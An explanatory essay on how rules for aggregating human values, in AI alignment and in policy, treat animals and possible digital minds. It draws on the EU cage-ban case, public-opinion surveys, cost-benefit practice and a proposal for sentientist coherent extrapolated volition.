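# Combining humanity's values when only some people care about non-humans

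## What it means to combine values when non-humans have no vote

Social choice theory studies how a group with differing preferences reaches one decision. It began with the Marquis de Condorcet's work on voting in 1785 and took its modern form with the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1951. AI researchers now draw on it because one AI system may act for millions of people who disagree about what it should do. Animals are an awkward case for the theory, as are digital minds (minds that run on computers), if any come to exist. Some people care about such beings for their own sake, while many others care a little or not at all. When a decision is based on everyone's values, its effect on non-humans depends on how those values are combined.

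### A decision about cages

The European Union has spent eight years on a decision of this kind. In 2018 the European Commission, which drafts EU law, registered End the Cage Age, a citizens' petition to ban cages for several kinds of farmed animal, which about 1.4 million people signed. In 2021 the Commission promised a bill by the end of 2023, but it missed that deadline. The General Court of the European Union, in *European citizens’ initiative ‘End the Cage Age’* (2026), held on 25 November 2026 that the Commission had failed in its duty to set a new timeline, but did not order a ban. In a 2026 speech, the Commission announced that it would propose phasing out cages for laying hens and broilers (chickens raised for meat).

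The stakes of an EU cage ban are large for the hens and small for each shopper. According to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages*, 135.2 million laying hens in the EU, 34.5% of the flock, lived in cages in 2025. A leaked draft of the bill gives existing farms twelve years to convert and estimates that production would cost about 0.3 euro cents more per egg. If producers pass on all of that, someone who eats an egg a day would pay roughly €1.10 more a year. The figure is provisional, and individual farmers could face much larger costs. Libertad Digital's *La Justicia europea respalda a los animalistas y acerca una factura millonaria* (2026), which is hostile to the ban, cites an industry estimate of more than €2.3 billion in new investment for Spain's egg producers alone. One farmer in Jaca estimated his own cost at about half a million euros.

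Suppose the EU handed this decision to an AI system and told it to act on everyone's values. The outcome could depend on how the system combined those values, even with the same people, hens and costs. If it gives each person one vote, and most people would rather have the cheaper egg, the cages stay. If it weighs how much each person minds, the shopper's €1.10 counts for little against the distress of someone who can't stop thinking about the hens, and the cages may go, though the farmer in Jaca would count heavily against removing them. If it adds in the hens' own welfare, the calculation includes another 135 million individuals. If it lets people make deals, those who care about the hens could pay farmers to convert, and as many hens leave their cages as the money covers.

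### Concern, rules, direction and strength

*Cosmopolitan concern* is caring about the welfare of beings for their own sake, whatever their species or physical makeup, including animals and possible digital minds. Someone can support a cage ban without having this concern, perhaps because they prefer the taste of free-range eggs, or because they are fond of hens but never think about fish. The *cosmopolitan minority* is the part of a population that holds cosmopolitan concern strongly enough to give something up for it.

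An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many people's values into one ranking of outcomes or one decision. Majority voting is an aggregation rule, and so is adding up how much everyone gains and loses. Majority voting uses only the direction of each person's preference, meaning which option they favour, while adding up gains and losses also uses its strength. The shopper who slightly prefers to save €1.10 and the farmer facing half a million euros of building work have preferences in the same direction but of very different strength.

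Even among rules that take in nothing but direction, the choice of rule can settle the outcome. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives a set of 23 ballots over three options, which could stand for any three policies:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
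| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The same ballots produce a different winner under each of three voting rules. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C gets 25, B gets 24 and A gets 20, so C wins. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes its ballots to their next choices. It eliminates C, which has 6. Four of those ballots go to A and two to B, so A wins by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. C beats A by 15 to 8, B beats C by 13 to 10, and A beats B by 12 to 11, so each option loses to another. The method drops the narrowest victory, A's over B, and B wins.

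Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule that works from rankings alone can always produce a consistent group ranking, follow any preference that everyone shares, rank two options solely by how people rank those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. One way out is to take the strength of people's preferences into account, but as Baum (2020) points out in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, somebody then has to measure that strength and compare it between people.

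### Why an AI that serves many people needs a rule

A developer can't avoid combining people's values by just training a system on what people like, because that training already includes an aggregation step. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of steering language models, human annotators judge the model's outputs, developers fit a scoring function to the judgements, and the model learns to score well. Annotators disagree, and the fitting combines their judgements into one score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, treats this step as an aggregation rule with failures of its own, and concludes that aligning AI with human values is largely a matter of finding fair principles for the diverse values people hold.

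Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, divides the problem into standing (whose values to include), measurement (how to find out what those values are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Designers have to decide all three beforehand. They cannot "let the AI figure it out", because any process the AI used to work out who counts would already include some parties and leave out others. Baum compares this with voting rights in the United States and elsewhere, where women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

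A concern for animals can be lost during measurement, before any values are combined. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A system that watched her driving would learn that she values speed, while one that gave her a questionnaire would learn that she values clean air. Similarly, many shoppers probably object to cages but buy eggs from caged hens. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes welfare preferences, which are about how well a person's own life goes, all-things-considered preferences, which include moral judgements, and elicited preferences, which are whatever a particular alignment technique draws out. These can differ, since someone who wants hens out of cages may expect no benefit from it. If a designer collects only welfare preferences, that person's concern will count for almost nothing, and no later aggregation rule can recover it.

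Whether animals' values are included could change how robots treat livestock. Robots already manage livestock in some places, and Baum thinks factory farming is an ideal candidate for automation because the work is dangerous, unpleasant and repetitive. Robots that learned their values only from humans could continue the present treatment of the animals, or make it worse if the callousness of a farm's management replaced the empathy of its farmhands. Robots that also learned values from the livestock might find gentler methods that leave nobody worse off. Where no such method exists, they would face a trade-off between human and animal interests. In the extreme case they might conclude that the animals should go free, which Baum acknowledges would not suit the people who eat them.

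### Why non-humans cannot speak for themselves

Groups left out of a decision procedure have usually had some way to push back. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, credits much of the past progress against discrimination and subjugation to the arguments, protests, strikes and movements of the people who suffered them. It adds that humans slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and that we can't rely on chickens to do the same.

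Animals cannot vote on a proposal they do not understand, and a caged hen cannot bargain by withholding her eggs. An animal's refusal works as a protest only if people recognise it as a refusal. Cows and frogs cannot fill in surveys either. Researchers can observe an animal's behaviour and scan its brain, but as Baum notes, the designers do not know what it is like to be a cow, so they have to make sweeping assumptions to infer from the data what the cow wants. Someone therefore has to choose a human proxy to try to describe the interests of animals that cannot describe their own.

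Children cannot vote either, and Baum suggests that this may do limited harm as long as their parents have a say, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. Most hens have no one so invested in them. Their nearest equivalent is the cosmopolitan minority, and the Luxembourg case shows how weak that link can be. The General Court of the European Union based its judgment on the Commission's duty to give citizens and the European Parliament information, sound administration, and a chance to take part in the debate. The caged animals were the topic of the petition but had no claim of their own in the court's reasoning. Their case was heard because a committee of humans wrote to the Commission, waited for a reply, and sued.

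Digital minds would raise a different difficulty. They might well be able to answer a questionnaire or argue their case, but their makers could have shaped the answers. Forethought imagines designers building minds that never complain and even enjoy a servitude that might still be bad for them. Neither silence nor cheerful testimony would then be evidence of contentment. Baum is a little more hopeful about measurement, since it may be possible to infer an AI's values from its code, perhaps with the help of another AI. Even then, the values a designer gave the AI might not be a good guide to its interests.

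### A hundred people and a thousand animals

A small numerical example makes the aggregation rules easier to compare. A community of 100 people is considering a rule that would protect 1,000 animals, each of which would gain 1 unit. The rule would also make food slightly more expensive. Ninety of the people are indifferent to the animals and would each lose 1 unit because of the higher prices. The other ten have cosmopolitan concern, and each would gain 12 units after subtracting their own loss from the higher prices. In a second version of the example, these ten care less and would each gain 5 units.

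| Group | Number | Effect on each, first version | Effect on each, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent people | 90 | −1 | −1 |
| People with cosmopolitan concern | 10 | +12 | +5 |
| Animals | 1,000 | +1 | +1 |

A majority vote defeats the rule by 90 to 10 in both versions. Adding up the strengths of the human preferences gives 120 − 90 = +30 in the first version, so the rule passes, and 50 − 90 = −40 in the second, so it fails. Under this method, the rule passes only if the ten supporters' preferences average more than 9 units each. Including the animals' own gains adds 1,000 to the sum, so the rule passes easily in both versions.

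The example makes a big assumption for now, that strengths are comparable between people, so that a unit for one person is the same size as a unit for another. Baum mentions one reason to doubt this: people often hold protected values, which they refuse to trade against anything. One person may hold that heavy pollution is forbidden, another that nobody may ever restrict how people drive, and an AI that tried to measure both would find infinite strength on each side. Some people hold protected values about cages, and some farmers may hold them about their land. A designer can rule out infinite strengths, but that misreports the preferences of the people who have them. Putting the animals on the same scale requires a further assumption, since their units measure welfare and the humans' units measure all-things-considered preferences.

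The example also simplifies the politics. Costs fall evenly on the ninety, whereas in Spain they would fall heavily on egg farmers. Real majorities are also not always indifferent. In California, 63% of voters backed Proposition 12, a law against intensive confinement of farm animals, according to the campaign group Humane World for Animals in *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded*. The example has ninety indifferent people because the choice of rule matters most when only a minority cares.

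The example raises three questions. The first is how much each aggregation rule dilutes the concern of the ten by mixing it with the indifference of the ninety. The second is whether trade can protect that concern where a vote would defeat it, given that the ten gain enough from the rule to compensate everyone else in the first version but not in the second. The third is whether reflection would lead the ninety to share the concern. Some proposals rely heavily on this last possibility, including coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea that an AI should act where humanity's wishes would agree if people knew more and had thought longer. Forethought doubts that reflection would bring most people to the same view, and puts more hope in trade between those who end up disagreeing, though only under the right conditions.

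## How many people care about non-humans, and how strongly

Real populations don't divide as neatly as the hundred-person example, in which ninety people are indifferent to animals and ten care a lot. In American surveys, most people say that farmed animals feel pain and that cages are wrong, yet nearly everyone eats meat. Someone can say that animals matter without ranking them close to humans, and can rank them fairly high without being willing to give anything up for them. The cosmopolitan minority consists of people who would give something up, and surveys measure that willingness least.

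### Saying that animals matter

Concern for animals looks strongest when people only have to agree with a statement. In 2017 the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit think tank, surveyed 1,094 American adults, and about 87% agreed that farmed animals feel pain roughly as humans do. Among those who gave an opinion, 49% supported a ban on factory farming, 47% a ban on slaughterhouses and 33% a ban on all animal farming. The institute has repeated the survey five times, most recently in 2025, and *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017–2025* (Anthis and Ladak, 2026) contains the answers of all 7,165 respondents. Two of the repeats found similar support for the slaughterhouse ban, at 44.8% and 49.1%. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey* (Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reported that 74.6% were uncomfortable with the animal farming industry.

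These numbers are hard to interpret. Closing every slaughterhouse would end most meat eating, but 97% of the 2017 respondents also agreed that eating animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to do. Animal Charity Evaluators said these answers seem contradictory. The institute acknowledged that earlier questions could have influenced later answers, and that people may have wanted to give the more admirable reply. It also reverse-worded few of its statements, which inflates support if some people tend to agree with whatever they read.

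Some people who supported banning slaughterhouses had not understood what the ban meant. In a 2018 survey for Oklahoma State University, Norwood and Murray asked everyone who supported it whether they had known that slaughterhouses are where livestock are killed, and that without slaughterhouses they could not eat meat. According to Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, 27.1% said they had not. Excluding those people lowered support from 47% to 34%. The share who had misunderstood was probably higher than 27.1%, since few people like to admit that they misunderstood a question they have just answered.

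Rethink Priorities, also a think tank, ran its own test in 2022. It told respondents that some members of Congress wanted to make slaughterhouses illegal, and gave them an argument on each side. Supporters said that killing animals is wrong and no way of doing it is humane. Opponents said that people have a right to eat meat, and that current practices are humane and keep meat affordable. Some respondents also had to explain their answer.

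| Survey | What respondents saw | Respondents | Support for the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, 2017 | One statement to agree or disagree with | 1,094 | 43% |
| Rethink Priorities, July 2022 | Arguments for and against | 350 | 20.4% |
| Rethink Priorities, July 2022 | Arguments, then a request for reasons | 350 | 7.9% |
| Rethink Priorities, August–September 2022 | Arguments, then a request for reasons | 2,698 | 15.7% |

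The 43% is the 2017 figure recalculated to include undecided respondents, which makes it comparable with the others. The drop from 20.4% to 7.9% is less certain than it looks, because the margins of error overlap and the two figures were 16.5% and 11.5% before Rethink Priorities weighted the answers to match the US population. The fall from 43% to about 16% in the larger survey is much more certain. Rethink Priorities concedes that some of that fall may come from the particular arguments used. Someone who hates how slaughterhouses treat animals but doesn't object to killing them painlessly might well reject a ban whose supporters say that all killing is wrong.

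More Americans oppose specific farming practices than support an outright ban on factory farming. Faunalytics' *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices* reports that 82% to 85% of the 1,049 American adults polled opposed battery cages, crates for pregnant sows, cramped barns and the killing of newly hatched chicks. According to Sentient Media, the poll was given the neutral title "Opinions on Farming Practices" to avoid attracting people with strong views. Social Change Lab's *Knowledge and attitudes to factory farming practices in the UK and US* reports 56% support for a ban in the UK and 45% in the US, and adds that people seldom think about the issue. Most of these organisations work with or for animal advocates, and none of their respondents had to give anything up by disapproving.

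### Ranking animals against humans

Psychologists have a better tool for comparing concern for animals with concern for people. Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, built the Moral Expansiveness Scale, on which people sort 30 entities into four concentric circles. An entity in the inner circle scores 3, and the person accepts an obligation to ensure its welfare. The outer circle scores 2 and the fringes score 1. An entity outside the boundary scores 0, which means that moral concern for it would be extreme or nonsensical. The 30 entities form ten groups of three, so each group can score up to 9 and the whole scale up to 90. In the first study, 117 Americans recruited online gave these average scores:

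| Group | Examples | Average score out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | Partner, close friend | 8.90 |
| Ingroup | Co-worker, fellow citizen | 6.40 |
| Revered people | Soldier, charity worker | 5.39 |
| Stigmatised people | Refugee | 5.35 |
| Outgroup | Foreign citizen, political opponent | 4.52 |
| High-sentience animals | Chimpanzee, dolphin, cow | 3.85 |
| Environment | Coral reef | 3.53 |
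| Low-sentience animals | Chicken, fish, bee | 2.64 |
| Plants | Redwood, rose bush | 2.52 |
| Villains | Murderer, terrorist | 1.10 |

On average, the respondents ranked animals below every human group except murderers, terrorists and child molesters. Chickens, fish and bees were in the same group and averaged 0.88 each, just below the level the scale calls the fringes. The scale defines those at the fringes as deserving minimal concern, with no personal responsibility for how anyone treats them. This low score contrasts with the 87% who think farmed animals feel pain much as humans do, but the two findings are compatible, because a person can believe that a hen suffers without feeling responsible for it.

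People disagreed much more about high-sentience animals than about family and friends. On a nine-point scale, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 2.35 for these animals and 0.40 for family and friends. Some people must have put cows and chimpanzees near the centre of their moral concern while others left them out. The average gap between these animals and human outgroups was 0.67 points, which is small compared with that spread, so some people probably rank a chimpanzee above a political opponent.

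People seem to disagree in much the same way in different countries. In *Moral expansiveness around the world*, Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 6,665 students from 41 university samples in 36 countries. The average was 45.93 out of 90, close to the American 44.21. Only about 4% of the variation was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. However, university students may be more alike across countries than the general population is, and richer countries supplied a disproportionate share of the samples.

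A total of 45 is also very little evidence of how much someone cares about animals. Someone who puts all fifteen people in the first five groups in the inner circle, and everything else outside the boundary, scores exactly 45. So does someone who puts family, friends and every animal, plant and landscape in the inner circle, and all other people outside the boundary. Kirkland and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not separate concern for different kinds of entity, and warn that the picture of circles may lead people to judge each entity relative to the others. Their data therefore support the claim that the breadth of concern varies widely within every society, but can't be used to work out what proportion of people anywhere care about animals.

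### Accepting a cost

Crimston and colleagues tested whether a high score goes with willingness to make sacrifices. In one study, people chose between pairs of goals, such as protecting the habitats of great apes and keeping the cost of living stable in America. They also said how likely they would be to give part of a large inheritance to causes such as saving chimpanzee habitats or restoring tuna populations. People with higher scores tended to favour animals and the environment more on both measures. The correlations were 0.44 for the choices and 0.35 for the stated likelihood of giving, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

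A later study asked participants to imagine that a dictator would wipe out a group unless one volunteer died painlessly in its place, and to say how many of the group would have to be at risk before they would volunteer. The groups included people from their home town, prisoners, chimpanzees, ants and coral reefs. High scorers were somewhat more willing to die for nearly all of them, but the correlations were weak (0.19 for chimpanzees and 0.11 for ants). These sacrifices were all imaginary. In the one test that involved a real sacrifice, participants could join a letter-writing campaign for the rights of non-human animals, and each extra point on the scale went with about 6% higher odds of joining. Correlations like these show who is more willing to give something up, but not how many people would do so or how much they would give up.

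What people eat is better evidence of how strongly they care about animals. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the diets of a nationally representative sample of 1,099 American adults from late 2024. Ninety per cent described themselves as meat-eaters, 2.5% as vegetarian and 0.5% as vegan. The 43% who said they would close the slaughterhouses is far larger than the 3% who were vegetarian or vegan. Rethink Priorities mentions a similar "vote-buy gap" for eggs, where many people vote to ban a product they buy.

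One explanation is that the stated concern is not real, but there are at least two others. Many shoppers think they are already doing their part. *Nearly Half of Americans Want to Ban Slaughterhouses* (2017), a news report on the Sentience Institute's first survey, reports that 75% of respondents believed they bought humanely raised products, while only about 1% of farmed animals live outside factory farms. Buying and voting also differ in cost and effect. Someone who buys cage-free eggs pays all of the extra price and helps perhaps one hen. Someone who votes for a ban on cages pays more only if it passes, and then everyone pays more and all hens are freed from cages. A person with modest concern could sensibly buy the cheaper eggs and vote for the ban.

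Diet is a poor measure of concern for non-humans. It misses people who eat meat but would pay for better treatment of animals, and it counts vegetarians who only care about their health. Purchases probably understate how much people care about animals, while agreement with a statement of concern probably overstates it.

Younger people may be more willing to pay for animal welfare. ASPCA's *Research and Surveys on Food & Farming Systems* reports a 2023 poll for the American animal-welfare charity in which 78.4% of adults under 30 were concerned about the welfare of animals raised for food, compared with 66.7% of older adults. The younger group was also more likely to say that this concern changed what they bought. These answers are self-reported and may not match actual purchases, and a single poll can't show whether younger people will stay concerned as they age.

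### Concern for digital minds

The Moral Expansiveness Scale has no digital minds among its 30 entities, so the evidence about them comes from separate surveys, most of them American. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,500 people's answers from one survey wave in 2021 and two in 2023. Sixty-nine per cent supported banning sentient AI, meaning AI that has feelings, and 38% supported legal rights for it. One in five thought that some AI systems were already sentient. Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026) reports that moral concern for AI welfare rose between 2021 and 2023, from a level that had already surprised the researchers.

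Support for a ban on sentient AI is hard to interpret. Someone might want a ban because the AI could suffer or because it frightens them, and respondents did report a high sense of threat from AI. Only the first motive would reflect cosmopolitan concern. The question about legal rights assumes that the AI has feelings, but when asked about real systems in 2024, 17% of the representative sample believed that sentient AI existed, 45% did not, and 38% were unsure. A person might be willing to protect any mind that suffers and still do nothing for an actual AI, because they doubt that it feels anything. This difficulty arises less with hens, since most people already think they feel pain.

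These numbers also depend on where researchers find respondents. Pauketat and colleagues put the same 2024 questions to the representative sample and to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. The two groups' answers differed significantly on 82% of the items. Support for banning sentient AI was 66% in the representative sample and 57% on Prolific, and the Prolific group showed less moral concern for AI. Vegetarians made up 5% of the Prolific group and 2.5% of the representative sample. Faunalytics and Rethink Priorities both used Prolific for their farming surveys, so their respondents may have been more sympathetic to animals than the public is, although Rethink Priorities weighted its answers to correct for some differences.

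### Wide and weak, or narrow and strong

The evidence fits a range of levels of concern better than a simple division into people who care and people who don't. A large share of the public, probably a majority in the US, cares enough about animals to disapprove of cages, but this concern has little effect on what most of them buy. A much smaller group would make real sacrifices for animals. The 3% who are vegetarian or vegan and the roughly 16% who would still ban slaughterhouses after reading the case against a ban are both crude markers for that group. Ten in a hundred is a reasonable guess for the cosmopolitan minority, at least among Americans, but the assumption that the other ninety are indifferent is too strong.

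Suppose sixty of the ninety care a little. In the second version of the example, the ten supporters gain 5 units each, everyone else loses 1 unit, and the sum is −40. If the sixty each get 0.75 units of satisfaction from knowing that the animals are safe, they lose only 0.25 each. The sum becomes 50 − 15 − 30 = +5, so the rule passes by that measure, but it still loses a vote 90 to 10. If they get 1.25 units instead, each of them gains 0.25 and the rule wins the vote 70 to 30, while the sum only rises to +35.

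The result of a majority vote therefore depends heavily on whether weak, widespread concern just outweighs what people would have to give up. The data are least reliable on this point because of wording effects and the gap between how people vote and what they buy. Adding up the strengths of people's concern is less sensitive to that threshold but requires knowing how much the committed few care. Trade depends on what those few would actually give up. None of these researchers measured that on a scale that allows comparison with other people's losses, so the evidence cannot settle whether the ten supporters would gain 12 units each or 5.

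## Counting non-humans through human concern or in their own right

Under *indirect counting*, non-humans count only as far as the people whose values go into the decision care about them. Under *direct counting*, the interests of non-humans are included in their own right, alongside those of humans. In the first section's example, indirect counting gives a total of +30 if the ten supporters gain 12 units each and −40 if they gain 5 each, so the rule passes only in the first case. Direct counting includes the animals' gain of 1,000 units, which outweighs the ninety people's loss of 90, so the rule passes in both cases. It would pass even if nobody cared about the animals, because the hundred people would then lose only 100 units in total.

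A designer who counts non-humans through human concern needs surveys of that concern. Counting them in their own right removes that need, but the designer then has to work out what a hen gains from leaving her cage and how that compares with a person's loss.

### People who carry an animal's interests

The political philosopher Robert Goodin held that all interests deserve representation, whoever has them, and thought that people could represent nature's interests in political decisions (Saward 2006, in *Representation*). A hen can't represent herself, but someone who values her can make her interests part of what they want, so that their vote reflects her interests too. Goodin called such interests "encapsulated".

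This form of indirect counting is appealing because nobody has to give hens seats in parliament or decide how many votes a hen deserves. Goodin conceded, though, that people might not fully take in nature's interests or represent them perfectly. The hundred-person example shows roughly how much could be left out. A supporter who gains 12 units after losing 1 to higher food prices must value the animals' protection at 13. The ten supporters' concern therefore adds 130 units to the decision, while the animals stand to gain 1,000. If each supporter gains only 5, their concern adds 60. Human concern may also not grow in proportion to the number of animals. If 10,000 animals were at stake instead of 1,000, the ten would probably not care ten times as much.

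Goodin treats the interests of natural things as facts that an "appreciator" only has to notice, whereas Saward thinks that anyone who represents nature has to interpret it, choosing what to portray and what to leave out. Two people may both have taken the hens' interests to heart, yet one wants bigger cages and the other wants no egg farms. Saward says much the same about Andrew Dobson, who proposed special members of parliament to act as proxies for animals. Dobson's account of what animals need to flourish looks reasonable, but it is still his interpretation. Human judgement therefore shapes what counts as the animal's interest whether a proxy or an ordinary voter speaks for it.

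### What a cost-benefit analysis includes

Governments face the same choice when they compare the costs and benefits of a policy in money. *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions* (Dusel and Wieck, 2025) gives the example of a policy that makes lameness less common among farmed pigs. An analyst who counts the pigs indirectly records the farmer's lower vet bills and the satisfaction people get from knowing that pigs are treated decently, while one who counts them directly records that the pigs are better off.

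Most analyses either ignore animals or count them only through people's concern for them. Analysts in the EU and the UK regularly use estimates of what people would pay for better farm animal welfare. The choice of estimate matters a lot, because shoppers generally pay less extra for higher-welfare products than they tell researchers they would. The same gap appeared between Americans' votes and their purchases.

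Some official analyses do consider how a policy affects the animals themselves, especially when its main purpose is to help them. According to Dusel and Wieck, these analyses describe the benefit in words or in units such as the number of animals affected, rather than in money. The monetary total therefore leaves out the benefit to the animals, and a minister who has read about it can still decide using the total alone.

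Researchers have tried to count animals in the total in their own right. Ideally, animals would spend their own income in a market and show how much they value, for example, a softer floor. But animals don't use money, so every method that uses money has to infer the price. Another approach measures the well-being of people and animals on one scale, without using money. Dusel and Wieck found no government that uses this method yet.

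### Filtering out preferences about others

Some philosophers would remove a person's concern for others before adding up preferences, which would rule out counting non-humans indirectly, through human concern. BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's case for this in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). A personal preference is about what I do or get, while an external preference is about what other people do or get. Dworkin argued that people have a right to equal consideration when society hands out goods and opportunities, and that this requires ignoring external preferences, because including them counts some people twice.

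Suppose Ann and Ben want the last place at a school equally badly, and three of Ann's friends want her to have it. If the friends' wishes are counted, Ann wins because she is popular. Her interest counts once through her own preference and again through each friend's. External preferences, which are preferences about what other people get, can also be hostile, and a neighbour's dislike of Ben should not lower his chances either.

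The economist John Harsanyi, who defended adding up people's preferences, first wanted to exclude only hostile ones, such as sadism, envy and malice. He reasoned that a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but that the malicious part of his personality has no claim to be counted. He later excluded friendly external preferences as well. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses filtering out external, moral, altruistic and antisocial preferences, which it calls "laundering preferences". Concern for hens is external, moral and altruistic, so only the filter for antisocial preferences would clearly keep it.

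If the sum includes only humans, filtering out all external preferences removes cosmopolitan concern, however strong it is. For each of the ten supporters, only the 1 unit they lose to higher prices still counts. The total falls to −100, and a vote on the filtered preferences would go 100 to 0 against the animals.

| What the sum includes | Supporters gain 12 each | Supporters gain 5 each |
|---|---|---|
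| Humans, with their concern for the animals | +30 | −40 |
| Humans, without that concern | −100 | −100 |
| Humans without that concern, plus the animals | +900 | +900 |
| Humans with that concern, plus the animals | +1,030 | +960 |

Dworkin's reason for the filter doesn't apply to animals when the sum includes only humans. Ann's interest is already in the sum, so her friends' support counts it a second time. The animals have no entry of their own, so their supporters' concern is the only count they get, and removing it takes them from one to zero. The worry about double counting is fair if the animals do have their own entry, as in the bottom row of the table. Someone who counts animals directly could accept Dworkin's filter and use the third row, where the rule passes easily. The damage comes from combining the filter with a humans-only sum, which a designer who collects only welfare preferences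 would do by accident.

A filter that removed only hostile preferences would keep the ten supporters' concern, but someone would have to decide which preferences are hostile. A supporter wants cages gone out of kindness to hens, but a neighbour who likes cheap eggs may see that wish as interfering with what other people eat.

### What one animal's unit is worth

The table counts a unit for an animal the same as a unit for a person, and the result of direct counting depends on that. If the sum leaves out human concern, the rule passes only if the animals' 1,000 units outweigh a human loss of 100, which requires an animal's unit to be worth more than a tenth of a person's.

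Some economists weight animals by how many neurons they have, as a stand-in for how much they can feel. A hen has well under a hundredth as many neurons as a person. If weights were strictly proportional to neuron counts, 1,000 hens would count for fewer than 10 units and the rule would fail. The animals would do worse than they do under indirect counting when the ten supporters gain 12 units each. Dusel and Wieck point out that such weights can make a pig count for less than a person even when the two feel equally bad. The philosopher Shelly Kagan accepts that. If a mouse and a human are drowning and have the same interests at stake, he thinks it would be absurd to flip a coin to decide which to save.

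Other researchers take the weights from people's moral convictions, for example through public surveys. This reintroduces indirect counting, because the animals are included in the sum but their weight depends on how much people think they should count. If the ten supporters say that an animal's unit should count fully and the other ninety say it should count for nothing, the average weight is 0.1. The majority's indifference thus reduces the animals' 1,000 units to 100, which exactly balances the people's loss.

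Direct counting also needs someone to speak for the animals. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued that acting for beings who can't instruct or judge you is caretaking, not representation. Vink (2019), in *The open society and its animals*, replies with the philosopher Joel Feinberg's argument that small children have trustees who act for them without instructions, and there is no logical reason why animals can't have them too. The trustee only needs to guess better than chance what is good for the animal. Unlike the ten supporters, a trustee has a duty to the animals that doesn't depend on the trustee's own feelings.

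Vink lists how much power to give such representatives as one of the main unsolved problems. In the hundred-person example, if trustees had ten votes, the rule would still lose 90 to 20. They would need at least 81 votes to win. If every animal had a vote, the trustees would have 1,000 votes and would decide the outcome however the people voted.

### Extending the extrapolation to every sentient being

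Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* applies direct counting to an imagined superintelligence, an AI so powerful that its goals would shape the future. The paper starts from Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), whose standard version considers only what humans alive today would want on reflection. Standard CEV therefore counts animals and digital minds indirectly, only as far as those humans would care about them on reflection.

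Moret compares this with two other versions of CEV. One extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive of the company that builds the AI, and the other only the wishes of men. After enough reflection, the chief executive might come to care about everyone equally. Most people would still reject the plan because he might not, which would leave everyone else unprotected. Moret argues that non-humans are in the same position under ordinary CEV, since their lives can go well or badly, the AI can affect them, and their safety would depend on the goodwill of others. If this is a good reason to extrapolate women's wishes as well as men's, it is also a good reason to include non-humans.

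Moret then argues that non-humans would be in more danger than the people left out of his two examples. Humans usually care more about those who are close and similar to them, and factory farming is evidence of how they treat those who are not. He asks readers to imagine that men had kept everyone else in conditions like those on factory farms. People in that world would have even more reason to distrust a plan that relied on what men would want on reflection. He thinks readers should lower their trust in human reflection about animals in the same way.

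The last part of Moret's argument is about scale. A civilisation that expands into space could spread wild animals and their suffering to other planets. It could also run vast numbers of digital minds as workers or in simulations. Digital minds would be easier to copy than humans, and it might be hard to tell whether they suffer. Moret thinks that even a modest chance of far more suffering than in all of Earth's history is a very strong reason to prefer a plan that makes it less likely. He believes that including the victims' wishes would make it less likely, because few wishes are stronger than the wish to escape intense suffering.

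His alternative, *Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, would have the AI pursue what all sentient beings would agree they wanted, given more time and better conditions for thought. The AI would model each mind, including a squirrel's, and work out what that mind would want if it could reason far better. Any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient would count. New beings would count once they existed, but the AI could not count beings it expected to create. Otherwise it could make its job easy by creating huge numbers of digital minds whose wishes were simple to satisfy.

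The comparison with men is the strongest part of Moret's case, but it only works for people who already accept that animals matter for their own sake, and he says little to persuade anyone else. His argument about scale depends on how likely reflective humans would be to tolerate such suffering, and he says only that the chance is not negligible.

### Whose agreement the project needs

One reason to include every human is practical and doesn't depend on who matters morally. People who fear that an AI will ignore them can resist the project or build a rival, so a promise to include everyone gives them a reason to cooperate. Including all of humanity also reassures each person that they won't be the next to be left out. Hens can't join the project or sabotage it, so on this view nobody needs to promise them anything. Concern for hens already counts through the wishes of the people who care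 about them.

Moret answers that many humans are just as powerless. Young children, people with severe cognitive disabilities and people who have never heard of AI can't bargain over it either, yet Yudkowsky thinks it would be wrong to leave them out. A defender of the coalition could say that including them requires little sacrifice and keeps the rule for whom to include clear. That is true, but it makes their inclusion a matter of convenience, and a company strong enough to go ahead alone would have no reason to include anyone else. Few people who want all of humanity included would accept that, so they must be relying partly on the idea that people matter whether or not they have power. They then need some other reason to stop at humans.

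### Being outnumbered

Direct counting could also leave humans with very little say. Suppose a different rule makes each of the hundred people 9 units worse off and each of the 1,000 animals 1 unit better off. The rule passes by 1,000 to 900, even though all hundred people oppose it. The problem is far worse with ants, because the food that keeps one person alive could feed an enormous number of them. If each ant counted even slightly, the sum might favour replacing people with ants.

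Yudkowsky worries that non-human wishes may be so unlike ours that we would not like the results. Moret considers predators, whose preferences include killing. He replies that their prey would be included in the process too, and that the victims' wish not to suffer would outweigh the predators' wish to hunt. But this reply relies on the victims' wishes being strong and numerous, and large numbers are what threaten humans in the ant example. The reply deals with cruel preferences, but it does not help much when two populations need the same land.

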